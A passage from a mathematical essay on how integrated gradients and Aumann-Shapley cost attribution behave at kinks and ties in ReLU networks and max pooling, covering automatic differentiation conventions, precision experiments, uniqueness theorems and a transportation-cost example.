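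*On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) reports that, for max pooling, libraries assign the whole derivative to the first entry in the window that attains the maximum. The minimum-norm rule would instead divide it equally among the tied entries. In another forum thread, *What is the gradient of relu(x) = max(0, x)*, a user who had looked through PyTorch's source code concluded that the convexity rule is guidance and that developers implement each function's derivative case by case. The reference page for the elementwise maximum in JAX, another library, gives no derivative at a tie.

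The two conventions give different shares for the two-pixel window from the previous section, $\max(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-0.2),\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.2))$, whose output rises by 0.6 between $(0,0)$ and $(0.8,0.8)$. The shares are $(0.6,0)$ if the first tied entry takes the whole derivative and $(0.3,0.3)$ if the tied entries split it. The two pixels are interchangeable, so under the first convention only their storage order determines which one gets the 0.6. In an evenly coloured part of a photograph, that convention can produce a regular pattern of high and low shares that matches nothing in the picture.

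### One function, several programs

A programmer can also build the maximum out of a ReLU, in two ways:

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+x_1 .$$

On the diagonal, the ReLU's input is zero in both programs, so the library returns a zero derivative for that term. The computed gradient is therefore the gradient of the last term, which is $(0,1)$ for the first program and $(1,0)$ for the second. From $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the first program attributes the entire change to the second coordinate, and the second program attributes it to the first coordinate.

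Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, note that automatic differentiation acts on programs, not on functions. They ran three programs for ReLU in TensorFlow: the built-in one, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)+t$, and the average of the two. At $t=0$, TensorFlow returned derivatives of 0, 1 and $1/2$, respectively.

All three values lie in the Clarke subdifferential $[0,1]$, so each is a defensible answer. But subtracting the first program from the second gives

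$$\mathrm{zero}(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)+t-\mathrm{ReLU}(t),$$

which equals 0 for every $t$, and TensorFlow returned a derivative of 1 for it at $t=0$. Here the function has no kink and the answer is simply wrong.

With one variable, the error affects a single point and has no effect on an integral. With two variables, it can affect a whole path. The program $x_1-\mathrm{zero}(x_1-x_2)$ simplifies to

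$$G(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+x_2 .$$

Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-y)=y$ for every $y$, $G$ equals $x_1$ everywhere, and its correct shares from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ are $(1,0)$. On the diagonal both ReLUs receive zero, so the library returns the gradient of the last term, $(0,1)$, and the computed shares are also $(0,1)$. This violates the dummy axiom, because the second coordinate receives the whole change although $G$ does not depend on it. Implementation invariance also fails, because a program that outputs $x_1$ computes the same function but has shares $(1,0)$. Completeness holds, since both pairs of shares add up to 1.

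| Program | Function | Returned shares |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$ | $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+x_1$ | $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| Average of the two programs above | $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | $(1/2,1/2)$ |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $(1,0)$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+x_2$ | $x_1$ | $(0,1)$ |

The error can be arbitrarily large. On the diagonal, automatic differentiation returns the gradient $(1,-1)$ for $\mathrm{zero}(x_1-x_2)$. Subtracting $c$ times this program from any other program leaves the output unchanged but moves $c$ units from the first share to the second. With $c=2$, the function $x_1$ gets the shares $(-1,2)$. The first share is negative although $x_1$ never decreases along a monotone path, so non-decreasing positivity fails too. Varying $c$ produces every pair of shares with the correct sum.

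A different convention for ReLU's derivative at zero would not prevent this. If the library returned $s$ there, the shares of $G$ would be $(2s,1-2s)$, which is correct only for $s=1/2$. But $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(y))$ is the same function as $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$, and the chain rule gives the first a derivative of $s^2$ at zero and the second a derivative of $s$. These agree only for $s=0$ or $s=1$, so no value of $s$ works for both examples. Bolte and Pauwels proved more generally that no nontrivial notion of derivative for functions can include everything that automatic differentiation returns. Adding a multiple of the zero program, shifted to the point in question, can make automatic differentiation return any number there.

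$G$ is an artificial example, and a trained network is unlikely to contain two units with exactly opposite weights that cancel in this way. Ties in max pooling do not require special weights, because equal patches in the image are enough to produce them.

### Why the shares still add up

Let $u(t)$ be the input of one ReLU in the network at time $t$ on the path. If $u$ stays at zero for a while, then $u'(t)=0$ during that time. The chain rule multiplies the library's value for the ReLU's derivative at zero by $u'(t)$, so the product is zero whatever that value is. This is correct, because the ReLU's output is not changing either. The library's value could affect the sum only at times when $u(t)=0$ but $u'(t)\ne 0$. Each of these times is isolated from the other zeros of $u$, so together they have length zero and do not change the sum.

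This argument applies only to the output's rate of change along the path, which is the sum of the coordinates' contributions. The individual contributions can still be wrong. In $G$, both ReLUs contribute nothing along the diagonal, so the term $x_2$ accounts for the whole increase. The sum is correct because $x_2$ grows at the same rate as $x_1$ there.

Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, extended the idea to other kinks. They start from a map $D$ that assigns to each point a set of candidate gradients. Each set must be nonempty and compact, and $D$ must have a closed graph, which means that limits of candidates at points approaching $x$ are themselves candidates at $x$. Such a map is a *conservative field* if

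$$\int_0^1\max_{v\in D(\gamma(t))}v\cdot\gamma'(t)\,dt=0$$

for every absolutely continuous loop $\gamma$. A loop is a path that ends where it began, and a path is absolutely continuous if it has a velocity at almost every time and the velocity integrates to the displacement. All the piecewise smooth paths of attribution theory qualify.

To see what the condition implies, follow any path $\gamma$ from one point to another and then return the same way. On the way out, the integrand is the largest value of $v\cdot\gamma'(t)$ among the candidates. On the way back the velocity has the opposite sign, so the integrand is minus the smallest value. The round trip is a loop, and therefore

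$$\int_0^1\Bigl(\max_{v\in D(\gamma(t))}v\cdot\gamma'(t)-\min_{v\in D(\gamma(t))}v\cdot\gamma'(t)\Bigr)dt=0 .$$

The difference in brackets is never negative, so it must be zero at almost every time $t$. At each such $t$, all candidates at $\gamma(t)$ have the same product with the velocity.

The integral of $v\cdot\gamma'$ also depends only on the endpoints, because two paths with the same endpoints form a loop when one of them runs backwards. It therefore determines a function $F$ up to a constant, and $D$ is then a conservative field *for* $F$. Integrating up to time $t$ and differentiating the result gives

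$$\frac{d}{dt}F(\gamma(t))=v\cdot\gamma'(t)\qquad\text{for every }v\in D(\gamma(t)),\text{ at almost every }t.$$

Completeness requires this chain rule. For any choice of candidate $v(t)$ at each time, as long as the integrals are defined, the shares $\int_0^1\gamma_i'(t)\,v_i(t)\,dt$ add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. The rule does not determine the individual shares, because two candidates can differ by a vector perpendicular to the path. On the diagonal, for example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ differ by $(1,-1)$, which is perpendicular to it. A common check on a computation of integrated gradients, whether the shares add up to the change in the output, therefore cannot detect errors in $v(t)$ that are perpendicular to the path.

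We must still show that the output of automatic differentiation belongs to a conservative field. Suppose the library's derivative for each of two consecutive layers satisfies the chain rule along absolutely continuous paths. The first layer maps such a path in the input space to a path in the space between the layers, which is also absolutely continuous because the first layer is Lipschitz on bounded sets. The chain rule for the second layer therefore holds along this new path, except at a set of times of length zero. Combining the two rules excludes two such sets, and a program with finitely many operations excludes only finitely many, so the excluded times still have total length zero.

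An argument that covers only almost every point in space would fail for composed layers, because the first layer may send all its inputs to points where the second has a kink. The second layer then has no gradient at any point it receives. An argument about paths still works because the second layer's chain rule holds along every path, including one that lies entirely on kinks.

For a straight segment, Bolte and Pauwels stated the consequence as a corollary. With $D_F$ for the set of possible outputs of automatic differentiation,

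$$F(x)-F(x')=\int_0^1 (x-x')\cdot D_F\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt .$$

The formula holds no matter which elements of $D_F$ the library returns. Integrated gradients, as computed by software, therefore satisfies completeness, apart from the error of approximating the integral with finitely many points.

A PyTorch example in Boustany's paper compares a tie at a single moment with a tie that lasts over a stretch of time. It uses two programs for the maximum of four numbers. When entries tie, one program returns the derivative of the first tied entry, and the other averages the derivatives of all tied entries. Boustany applied both to $t\cdot x$ for a fixed vector $x$ and took the difference of their derivatives with respect to $t$. For $x=(1,2,3,4)$ the entries tie only at $t=0$, where the programs return 1 and 2.5, a difference of $-1.5$. At the other values tested the difference is 0. For $x=(1.4,1.4,1.4,1.4)$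 the entries tie at every $t$, but both programs give a rate of 1.4, and the measured difference of about $6\times10^{-8}$ is rounding error.

The theory covers functions that have a conservative field, which Bolte and Pauwels call *path differentiable*. These include

- convex and concave functions;
- functions that satisfy one of two weaker regularity conditions from optimisation, Clarke regularity or prox-regularity, or whose negatives do;
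- Lipschitz functions that are semialgebraic, meaning that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe their graphs.

Networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling are semialgebraic. The broader class of functions definable in an o-minimal structure also includes networks with sigmoid and tanh units. The distance to a straight line has no gradient at any point on the line, but it is covered because it is convex.

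A Lipschitz function need not be path differentiable. Bolte and Pauwels cite work by Wang and others that implies that a generic function with Lipschitz constant 1 is not. They call this paradoxical, since most functions that arise in applications are path differentiable. The theory also excludes functions with jumps, because every function with a conservative field is Lipschitz on bounded sets.

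For path differentiable functions, the Clarke subdifferential is the smallest conservative field whose sets are all convex. Automatic differentiation can return elements outside it. For $G$ the Clarke subdifferential is $\{(1,0)\}$ everywhere, but the library returns $(0,1)$ on the diagonal. Boustany gives an example in which the function does have a kink. The function $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y)-\tfrac13\mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$ has slope $\tfrac13$ to the left of zero and 2 to the right, but the library returns 0 at zero.

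### Experiments on training

In exact arithmetic, the choice of derivative matters only for a set of weights with zero volume. Computers work with finitely many numbers, so exact zeros and ties are more common in practice, especially at low precision. Two studies measured how much the choice of derivative affects training.

In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021) compared the values 0 and 1 for the derivative of ReLU at zero, in fully connected networks and in two families of image networks, VGG and ResNet. They reported that the two values gave different gradients about half of the time with 32-bit numbers, always with 16-bit, and never with 64-bit. They also reported that the choice strongly affected learning, and that 0 worked best with plain stochastic gradient descent. In 2023 they published an erratum that, according to Boustany,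 considerably lowered their estimate of the effect on learning.

Boustany's own experiments concerned max pooling. The first used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at 32-bit precision. Boustany compared the gradients under the first-entry rule with those under averaging for 1,000 random settings of the weights. The two rules gave different gradients every time, although two copies of the same program always agreed exactly. The difference was between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the size of rounding error, in 98.78 per cent of cases, and clustered around $10^{-3}$ in the other 1.22 per cent.

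A second experiment used VGG11, a larger image network, with 1,000 random weight settings and all of CIFAR10. Boustany counted a difference only if it exceeded a threshold meant to exclude rounding error. At 32 and 64 bits, the threshold was the largest variation between repeated runs of the same program on a graphics processor that does not always perform operations in the same order. At 16 bits, it was the smallest nonzero difference between the two ReLU conventions.

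| Precision | Weight settings affected | Batches of images affected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 100% |
| 32 bits | 100% | 46.67% |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0% |

A weight setting counts as affected if even one example is affected, so the second column is more informative. At 32-bit precision, larger batches were affected more often, and so were networks with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales intermediate values. Deepening the network from 11 to 19 layers made little difference.

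These frequent differences had almost no influence on learning. Boustany trained VGG11 on CIFAR10 with a family of rules

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{first tied entry}+\beta\cdot\text{average over tied entries},$$

where $\beta=0$ is the usual max-pooling rule and $\beta=1$ is averaging. At 16 bits, training was stable and accurate for $\beta$ equal to 0, 1, 10 and 100, but the gradients exploded for values above 1,000. At 32 bits, training became unstable at about $\beta=10{,}000$, and batch normalisation mostly cured that. Such large values have no practical use. Boustany nevertheless recommended $\beta=1$, because it gives the derivative with the smallest norm.

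Both studies measured the derivatives of a training loss with respect to a network's weights, but integrated gradients uses derivatives with respect to the input. The same tie can affect the two very differently. Suppose again that two patches in one pooling window are equal, $p=q$. The derivative of the first patch's response, $w\cdot p+b$, with respect to the filter $w$ is $p$. If the second patch is selected instead, the derivative is $q$, which is the same vector. The filter's training gradient therefore does not depend on which patch is selected, except through rounding. The derivative with respect to the pixels is $w$ on the selected patch and zero on the other (where the patches do not overlap), so changing the selection moves the whole contribution from one part of the image to another. The choice made at a tie can thus change the training gradient by only $10^{-8}$ but change the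 attribution completely, so the small effects on training are weak evidence that the convention is harmless for integrated gradients.

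## Uniqueness when paths only cross kinks

The classical uniqueness proof covers only $C^1$ functions because it needs approximating polynomials whose gradients converge uniformly, which don't exist for a function with a kink. Two later theorems, one from 1984 on transport costs and one from 2022 on neural networks, use a weaker kind of approximation to prove uniqueness for functions with kinks. Both require a path that only crosses the kinks. If the path runs along a kink, infinitely many rules satisfy the axioms of the network theorem.

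### Costs whose kinks the diagonal crosses

Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, worked with cost functions that are smooth in pieces. Each function $F$ in their main class is continuous, with $F(0)=0$. Finitely many hyperplanes divide its domain into regions, and on each region $F$ agrees with a $C^1$ function. Every hyperplane must have the form

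$$\lambda_1x_1+\dots+\lambda_nx_n=\alpha,\qquad \lambda_j\ge 0\text{ for all }j,$$

with at least one $\lambda_j$ positive.

The condition on the signs keeps the diagonal from running along a kink. For a vector $a$ of positive demands, the left-hand side at the point $ta$ is $t(\lambda\cdot a)$, which increases with $t$ and so equals $\alpha$ at most once. The line $x_1-x_2=0$ has coefficients of opposite signs, so the class does not contain $\max(x_1,x_2)$. Samet and colleagues gave this function as an example to which the Aumann-Shapley formula does not apply. It is the value of a simple linear programme that finds the smallest $y$ that is at least $x_1$ and at least $x_2$.

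Transport costs always meet the condition. In a transportation problem, several origins with limited stocks supply several destinations, and a planner looks for the cheapest way to ship everything. The minimum cost can have a kink only where the total demand of some group of destinations equals the total stock of some group of origins. Each demand enters such an equation with coefficient 0 or 1, so no demand has a negative coefficient.

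The axioms are the five from the 1982 theorem for smooth functions: completeness, additivity, positivity, consistency and rescaling invariance. Samet and colleagues proved that the Aumann-Shapley formula is the only price mechanism on their class that satisfies all five. They proved the same for two smaller classes, the piecewise linear functions in the main class and the linear combinations of costs from a generalised transportation problem. The smaller classes need their own proofs because the axioms impose fewer constraints on a mechanism defined for fewer functions.

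Their example has two origins with 20 units each and two destinations that need 20 units each. The costs per unit are as follows.

| | To destination 1 | To destination 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From origin 1 | 10 | 15 |
| From origin 2 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The cheapest plan ships from origin 1 to destination 2 and from origin 2 to destination 1, for a total cost of $300+20{,}000=20{,}300$. If each destination paid for its own shipments, destination 1 would pay 1,000 per unit and destination 2 only 15, even though shipping to destination 1 costs less than shipping to destination 2 from either origin.

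The Aumann-Shapley prices come from increasing both demands together from 0 to 20. Until they reach 10 each, origin 1 can supply everything, and the marginal costs are 10 and 15. After that, origin 1 has no spare stock. Another unit for destination 1 must come from origin 2 and costs 1,000. Another unit for destination 2 still comes from origin 1 at a cost of 15, but it displaces a unit for destination 1, which now costs 1,000 instead of 10. The marginal cost for destination 2 is therefore $15+990=1{,}005$. Each pair of marginal costs applies for half of the path, so the prices are

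$$\tfrac12(10+1{,}000)=505\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12(15+1{,}005)=510 .$$

They raise exactly 20,300, and destination 1 pays slightly less per unit. Charging the later marginal costs, 1,000 and 1,005, for all units would raise 40,100.

The kinks in this example lie on the lines $x_1+x_2=20$ and $x_2=20$. The path meets the first halfway and the second only at its endpoint.

Because the diagonal only crosses kinks, the prices also vary continuously with the demands. Samet and colleagues used this continuity to prove that, under standard assumptions about consumers, there is an equilibrium in which consumers facing the prices choose the same demands from which the prices were calculated.

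### Approximation from above and below

A kinked function can be approximated by smooth functions whose gradient is never smaller than its own, or never larger, although their gradient can't be close to its own everywhere. Positivity then implies that their shares are also never smaller, or never larger, than the kinked function's shares.

As an example, let $F=\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$ with $s=x_1+x_2$, baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Take any rule that satisfies linearity and non-decreasing positivity and equals integrated gradients on smooth functions. The slope of $F$ with respect to $s$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $s=1$. For a small $\delta>0$, let $u$ be the function of $s$ that starts at 0 with slope 0, and whose slope climbs steadily to 1 between $s=1-\delta$ and $s=1$. Let $\ell$ be the same except that its slope climbs between $s=1$ and $s=1+\delta$.

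Both functions are $C^1$. The slope of $u$ is never below that of $F$, and the slope of $\ell$ is never above it. The differences $u-F$ and $F-\ell$ are therefore non-decreasing, and the rule gives them non-negative shares. By linearity,

$$\tfrac12-\tfrac{\delta}{4}=A_1(\ell)\le A_1(F)\le A_1(u)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{\delta}{4}.$$

Letting $\delta$ go to zero gives $A_1(F)=1/2$, the integrated-gradients share. However small $\delta$ is, the slopes of $u$ and $F$ still differ by almost 1 just below $s=1$. This does not affect the limit, because the path crosses that stretch in time $\delta/2$.

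Samet and colleagues did the same for their whole class. They first averaged $F$ over small boxes, which makes it $C^1$ and hardly changes its gradient away from the kinks. In a narrow strip around each hyperplane, they then added a function steep enough to outweigh any slope of $F$. This gave an upper bound, and subtracting the function instead gave a lower bound. The diagonal crosses a strip in a time proportional to the strip's width, so the steep function's effect on the prices vanishes as the strips shrink. The signs of the coefficients matter here too, because the steep function depends on $\lambda\cdot x$ and is non-decreasing in every coordinate only if no $\lambda_j$ is negative.

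The two smaller classes present another obstacle. The classical proof starts from polynomials, but piecewise linear functions have constant gradients on their regions, so these classes contain no polynomials of degree two or more. Samet and colleagues approximated each power $z^l$ by piecewise linear functions of one variable, whose slopes converge uniformly to the slope of $z^l$. This is possible because step functions can uniformly approximate a continuous slope, even though continuous functions can't uniformly approximate a jump. A rule for piecewise linear costs therefore extends to polynomials, where the classical theorem determines it.

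### Networks built from analytic layers and ReLUs

The kinks of a neural network need not lie on hyperplanes with non-negative coefficients, or on hyperplanes at all. For instance, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1x_2-\tfrac14)$ has its kink on a hyperbola. Lundstrom and colleagues therefore defined a class of networks by their layers. In the formal version by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, a network is a composition

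$$F=S_m\circ L_m\circ\dots\circ S_1\circ L_1 ,$$

where each $L_k$ is real-analytic and each $S_k$ either applies a ReLU to a component or leaves it unchanged. The class includes fully connected layers, skip connections, softmax, and activations such as sigmoid and swish. It also includes max pooling, because a ReLU and linear operations are enough to build a maximum.

For every such network, the box between baseline and input splits into an open set $U$, where the network is analytic, and a closed set $N$ with zero volume. The proof goes through the layers in order. Analytic layers add no new kinks, so we only need to check the maximum of two earlier outputs $g$ and $h$.

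If $g$ and $h$ are analytic near a point, their maximum can fail to be analytic there only if $g-h$ is zero at the point but not identically zero on any ball around it. The zeros of an analytic function that is not identically zero on a ball have zero volume, and countably many balls cover the region, so $N$ still has zero volume after all these points are added.

This construction can put points into $N$ where the network has no kink. For the program $G$ in the previous section, which computes $x_1$ with two ReLUs that cancel, it would put the whole diagonal into $N$. Since $G$ and $x_1$ are the same function, the program without ReLUs gives a better $N$, no larger than the edge of the box.

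### The extension theorem

On smooth functions, a rule that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity is a mixture of monotone paths. For a given baseline $x'$ and input $x$, let $\mu$ be the probability measure on paths that describes the mixture. The theorem of Lundstrom and colleagues, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restated it, concerns a network $F$ in the class above to which the rule also assigns shares. If $\mu$-almost every path spends zero total time in $N$, then

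$$A(x,x',F)=\int A^{\gamma}(x,x',F)\,d\mu(\gamma).$$

The measure is the same $\mu$ as for smooth functions, so a rule that uses the straight line for smooth networks cannot switch to the Shapley-Shubik average for ReLU networks whose kinks the line only crosses.

The original 2022 condition on $N$ required the points of the path that lie in $N$ to form a null set. In two or more dimensions every path has zero volume, so a reader who took "null" to refer to volume would accept even a path that never leaves $N$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's 2023 preprint instead requires the set of times $t$ at which $\gamma(t)$ is in $N$ to be null, which excludes such paths. The 2025 journal version keeps this condition.

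For the proof, shift and reflect the coordinates so that the baseline is zero and no coordinate of $x$ is negative. Fix one coordinate $i$, and let $K$ be a Lipschitz constant of $F$.

**Positivity in one coordinate.** Non-decreasing positivity applies only to functions that never fall in any coordinate, but the proof compares functions in coordinate $i$ alone. Suppose $H$ is Lipschitz and never falls as $x_i$ increases. For large enough constants $c_j$, the function

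$$H(y)+\sum_{j\ne i}c_jy_j$$

never falls in any coordinate, so its $i$th share is non-negative. The added terms don't depend on $x_i$, so their $i$th share is zero by dummy. Linearity then gives $A_i(H)\ge 0$.

**Bounds on the derivative.** Let $f^-$ equal $\partial_iF$ on $U$ and $-K$ on $N$. Since $\partial_iF$ is never less than $-K$, $f^-$ takes its lowest possible value wherever it may be discontinuous. By Baire's theorem, such a function is the limit of an increasing sequence of continuous functions, and by the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, polynomials can replace these functions. This gives polynomials $p_m$ that lie below $f^-$ everywhere, converge to it at each point, and share a common bound. The convergence need not be uniform, so the limit may have jumps.

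Integrating $p_m$ in the $i$th coordinate gives a polynomial $P_m$ with $\partial_iP_m=p_m$. Similarly, let $f^+$ equal $\partial_iF$ on $U$ and $+K$ on $N$, and approximate it from above by polynomials $q_m=\partial_iQ_m$.

**Ordering the shares.** Move along a line on which only $x_i$ changes. In $U$, the derivative of $F-P_m$ is $\partial_iF-p_m$, which is positive. In $N$, the derivative of $F$ may not exist, but if it does, it is at least $-K$ and $p_m$ is smaller than that. Since $F-P_m$ is Lipschitz, it is the integral of its derivative along the line, so it never falls. Applying positivity in one coordinate to $F-P_m$, and likewise to $Q_m-F$, gives

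$$A_i(P_m)\le A_i(F)\le A_i(Q_m).$$

This step needs the rule to assign shares to $F$ and to the differences between $F$ and polynomials. The theorem assumes that the rule covers $F$. The rule also covers the differences because linearity, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state it, requires a rule that applies to two functions to apply to their weighted sums.

**Passing to the limit.** The theorem for smooth functions gives the shares of $P_m$ and $Q_m$ as averages of path integrals. The integrands have a common bound and converge at every point, so the dominated convergence theorem allows the limit inside the integrals:

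$$\int\!\int_0^1\gamma_i'(t)f^-(\gamma(t))\,dt\,d\mu(\gamma)\;\le\;A_i(F)\;\le\;\int\!\int_0^1\gamma_i'(t)f^+(\gamma(t))\,dt\,d\mu(\gamma).$$

The functions $f^-$ and $f^+$ differ only on $N$. If almost every path spends zero time there, the two sides are equal, and both are the average of the path methods applied to $F$.

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Non-decreasing positivity | Orders the shares of $F$ and the polynomials |
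| Dummy | Removes the terms added in the other coordinates |
| Linearity | Turns the sign of $A_i(F-P_m)$ into a comparison of two shares |
| Completeness | Enters through the smooth theorem, which gives the polynomials' shares |
| The rule assigns shares to $F$ | Needed for $A_i(F)$ to exist |
| Zero time in $N$ | Makes the two limits equal |

The inequality before the last step holds for every path, including those that run along kinks. Its two sides differ by $2K$ times the average distance that coordinate $i$ moves while the path is in $N$. So if a path runs along a kink only briefly, the axioms still determine the shares to within a small error.

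### From a mixture to integrated gradients

The theorem carries a mixture over from smooth functions to networks but doesn't choose the mixture. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn gave several sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients. One set replaces dummy with two conditions that resemble those of 1982:

- *Affine scale invariance*: shifting or stretching the scale of a coordinate does not change the shares, so a model has the same attributions whether it takes temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit.
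- *Proportionality*: if the output depends only on the sum of the coordinates and the baseline is zero, each share is proportional to the coordinate's value.

Another set of axioms keeps dummy and adds symmetric monotonicity, which compares coordinates. If $F$ never rises faster with $x_i$ than $G$ rises with $x_j$, then $i$'s share of $F$ per unit of change in $x_i$ must not exceed $j$'s share of $G$ per unit of change in $x_j$. For networks with kinks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restated this condition with slopes over small finite steps instead of derivatives.

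These results apply only where integrated gradients is defined, so they do not determine the shares at a tie. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat a path method as defined if each partial derivative exists at almost every time, and they list completeness among the properties of integrated gradients on this domain. But a short calculation with the median of three numbers shows that completeness can fail even when these partial derivatives exist.

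The median belongs to the network class because it is a combination of maxima and minima. With baseline $(0,0,0)$ and input $(1,1,1)$, the path consists of the points $(t,t,t)$. Changing one coordinate at such a point leaves the other two at $t$, so the median stays at $t$. All three partial derivatives therefore exist and equal zero along the path, and the formula gives the shares $(0,0,0)$. But the median rises from 0 to 1, so these shares violate completeness.

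The example does not affect the extension theorem, because this path lies entirely in $N$. Lerma and Lucas's corrected completeness theorem also excludes the example, since it requires $F$ to be differentiable on the path, not just to have partial derivatives. The characterisations of integrated gradients need a similar restriction, for instance to paths that only cross kinks.

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the Aumann-Shapley formula to quantities that depend on many agents at once, and checks the crossing condition directly. One of these quantities depends on how the agents' values rank and is not differentiable where two values cross. On the straight line from zero, all values grow in proportion, so the ranking never changes after the start and the path stays off the kinks. This argument requires distinct values, since two agents with equal values are tied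 along the entire line.

Other recent papers replace the network with a smooth one. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for twice differentiable functions, a family of attribution methods stays close to the gradient multiplied by the input. It extends the result to ReLU networks by averaging each network over small neighbourhoods. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* also averages the network and states its theorem for the averaged version. These results apply to smooth functions close to the network. Whether the shares converge as the averaging width goes to zero is a separate question, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn answered for one kind of smoothing, again for paths that only cross kinks.

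*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites the 2025 version of the characterisations and describes its subject as attribution "for differentiable and tree-structured models". Many readers would count ReLU networks as differentiable in this sense, although they are differentiable only almost everywhere. At a tie, whether the axioms determine the shares depends on whether the function is differentiable everywhere or only almost everywhere.

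### What the axioms leave open at a tie

Let $F=\max(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, and consider a rule that equals integrated gradients on smooth functions. Its measure $\mu$ puts all the weight on the straight line from the baseline to the input, which lies entirely on the kink $x_1=x_2$.

The general bounds $-K$ and $K$ are unnecessarily wide here. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 0 on one side of the diagonal and 1 on the other, and a line on which only $x_1$ changes meets the diagonal just once. The proof therefore still works if $f^-$ is 0 on the diagonal and $f^+$ is 1. The result is

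$$0\le A_1(F)\le 1 ,$$

and the second share is $1-A_1(F)$. Non-decreasing positivity and completeness give this range immediately, because the maximum never falls and rises by 1 in total. The approximation by polynomials adds nothing.

No better argument from the same axioms could narrow the range, because for every number in it some rule gives that number as the first share. The following is a derivation of such rules, not a published theorem. Start with the paths

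$$\gamma_\varepsilon(t)=\bigl(t,\;t+\varepsilon t(1-t)\bigr),\qquad 0<\varepsilon\le 1 ,$$

which have the same endpoints as the straight line but bend slightly above it. The second coordinate changes at rate $1+\varepsilon(1-2t)$, which is never negative, so the paths are monotone. Define a rule $R$ by

$$R(F)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}A^{\gamma_\varepsilon}(F).$$

If $F$ is $C^1$, its gradient at $\gamma_\varepsilon(t)$ converges uniformly to its gradient at $(t,t)$, and the path's velocity converges to $(1,1)$, so the limit is integrated gradients.

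Now suppose $F$ is piecewise linear, so that its kinks lie on finitely many lines in the plane. A line that doesn't contain the diagonal meets it at most once. At all other times $t$, the points $(t,t)$ and $\gamma_\varepsilon(t)$ are on the same side of that line once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. If the diagonal itself is one of the lines, $\gamma_\varepsilon(t)$ lies above it for every $t$ strictly between 0 and 1. For all but finitely many $t$, the gradient at $\gamma_\varepsilon(t)$ therefore settles at a fixed value $g(t)$, the gradient of $F$ just above the diagonal. The gradients are bounded, so the limit exists and equals

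$$R_i(F)=\int_0^1g_i(t)\,dt .$$

The rule satisfies all four axioms on piecewise linear functions, on $C^1$ functions and on sums of the two. Each $\gamma_\varepsilon$ is a monotone path that only crosses the kinks, so its path method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity. These axioms are equations and inequalities of the form $A_i\ge0$, so they still hold in the limit. The rule also satisfies implementation invariance, since it depends only on the function. For any other baseline or input, the rule can be defined as integrated gradients, because none of the four axioms relates shares at different endpoints.

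Just above the diagonal, $\max(x_1,x_2)$ equals $x_2$, so $g(t)=(0,1)$ and $R$ gives the shares $(0,1)$. The mirror-image paths $(t+\varepsilon t(1-t),\,t)$ bend below the diagonal and give $(1,0)$. A weighted average with weight $\lambda$ on the mirror-image rule and $1-\lambda$ on $R$ still satisfies the four axioms and equals integrated gradients on smooth functions, but its shares of the maximum are $(\lambda,1-\lambda)$. Every split between $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ is therefore compatible with the axioms.

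All these rules agree with integrated gradients whenever the diagonal only crosses kinks, as the extension theorem requires, so an axiom that applies only to those cases cannot exclude any of them.

The four axioms also leave the shares undetermined in the earlier examples. For the two-pixel max-pooling window, whose output rises by 0.6, software returned the shares $(0.6,0)$ or $(0.3,0.3)$, depending on how the library treats ties. The mirror-image rule gives $(0.6,0)$ and the average with $\lambda=1/2$ gives $(0.3,0.3)$, so the axioms allow both conventions. For the Danish waterworks Nordenskov Vandværk, they allow any charge between about 180,000 and 356,000 kroner for producing water.

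An axiom that gives interchangeable coordinates equal shares would fix the shares for the maximum at $(1/2,1/2)$, but not those for the waterworks' bill, because producing and distributing water do not enter the cost symmetrically. Splitting the bill requires stronger axioms, which economists found in the theory of games with a continuum of players.

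## Values of nonatomic games without derivatives

The axioms for path methods allow any split at a tie because they treat each good as a single unit. Game theorists instead treat a good as a mass of tiny players and require that the split not depend on the players' names. This condition is much stronger than requiring equal shares for interchangeable goods, because it applies to every way of grouping the players. It determines the split at many kinks, including some where the goods are not interchangeable.

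### Games with a continuum of players

A game in this theory is a function $v$ that gives a worth $v(S)$ to each coalition $S$, with $v(\emptyset)=0$. The players form a continuum $I$, for instance the interval $[0,1]$, and the coalitions are its measurable subsets. A measure on $I$ is nonatomic if no single player has positive measure. Most games of interest here have the form

$$v(S)=f\bigl(\mu_1(S),\dots,\mu_k(S)\bigr),$$

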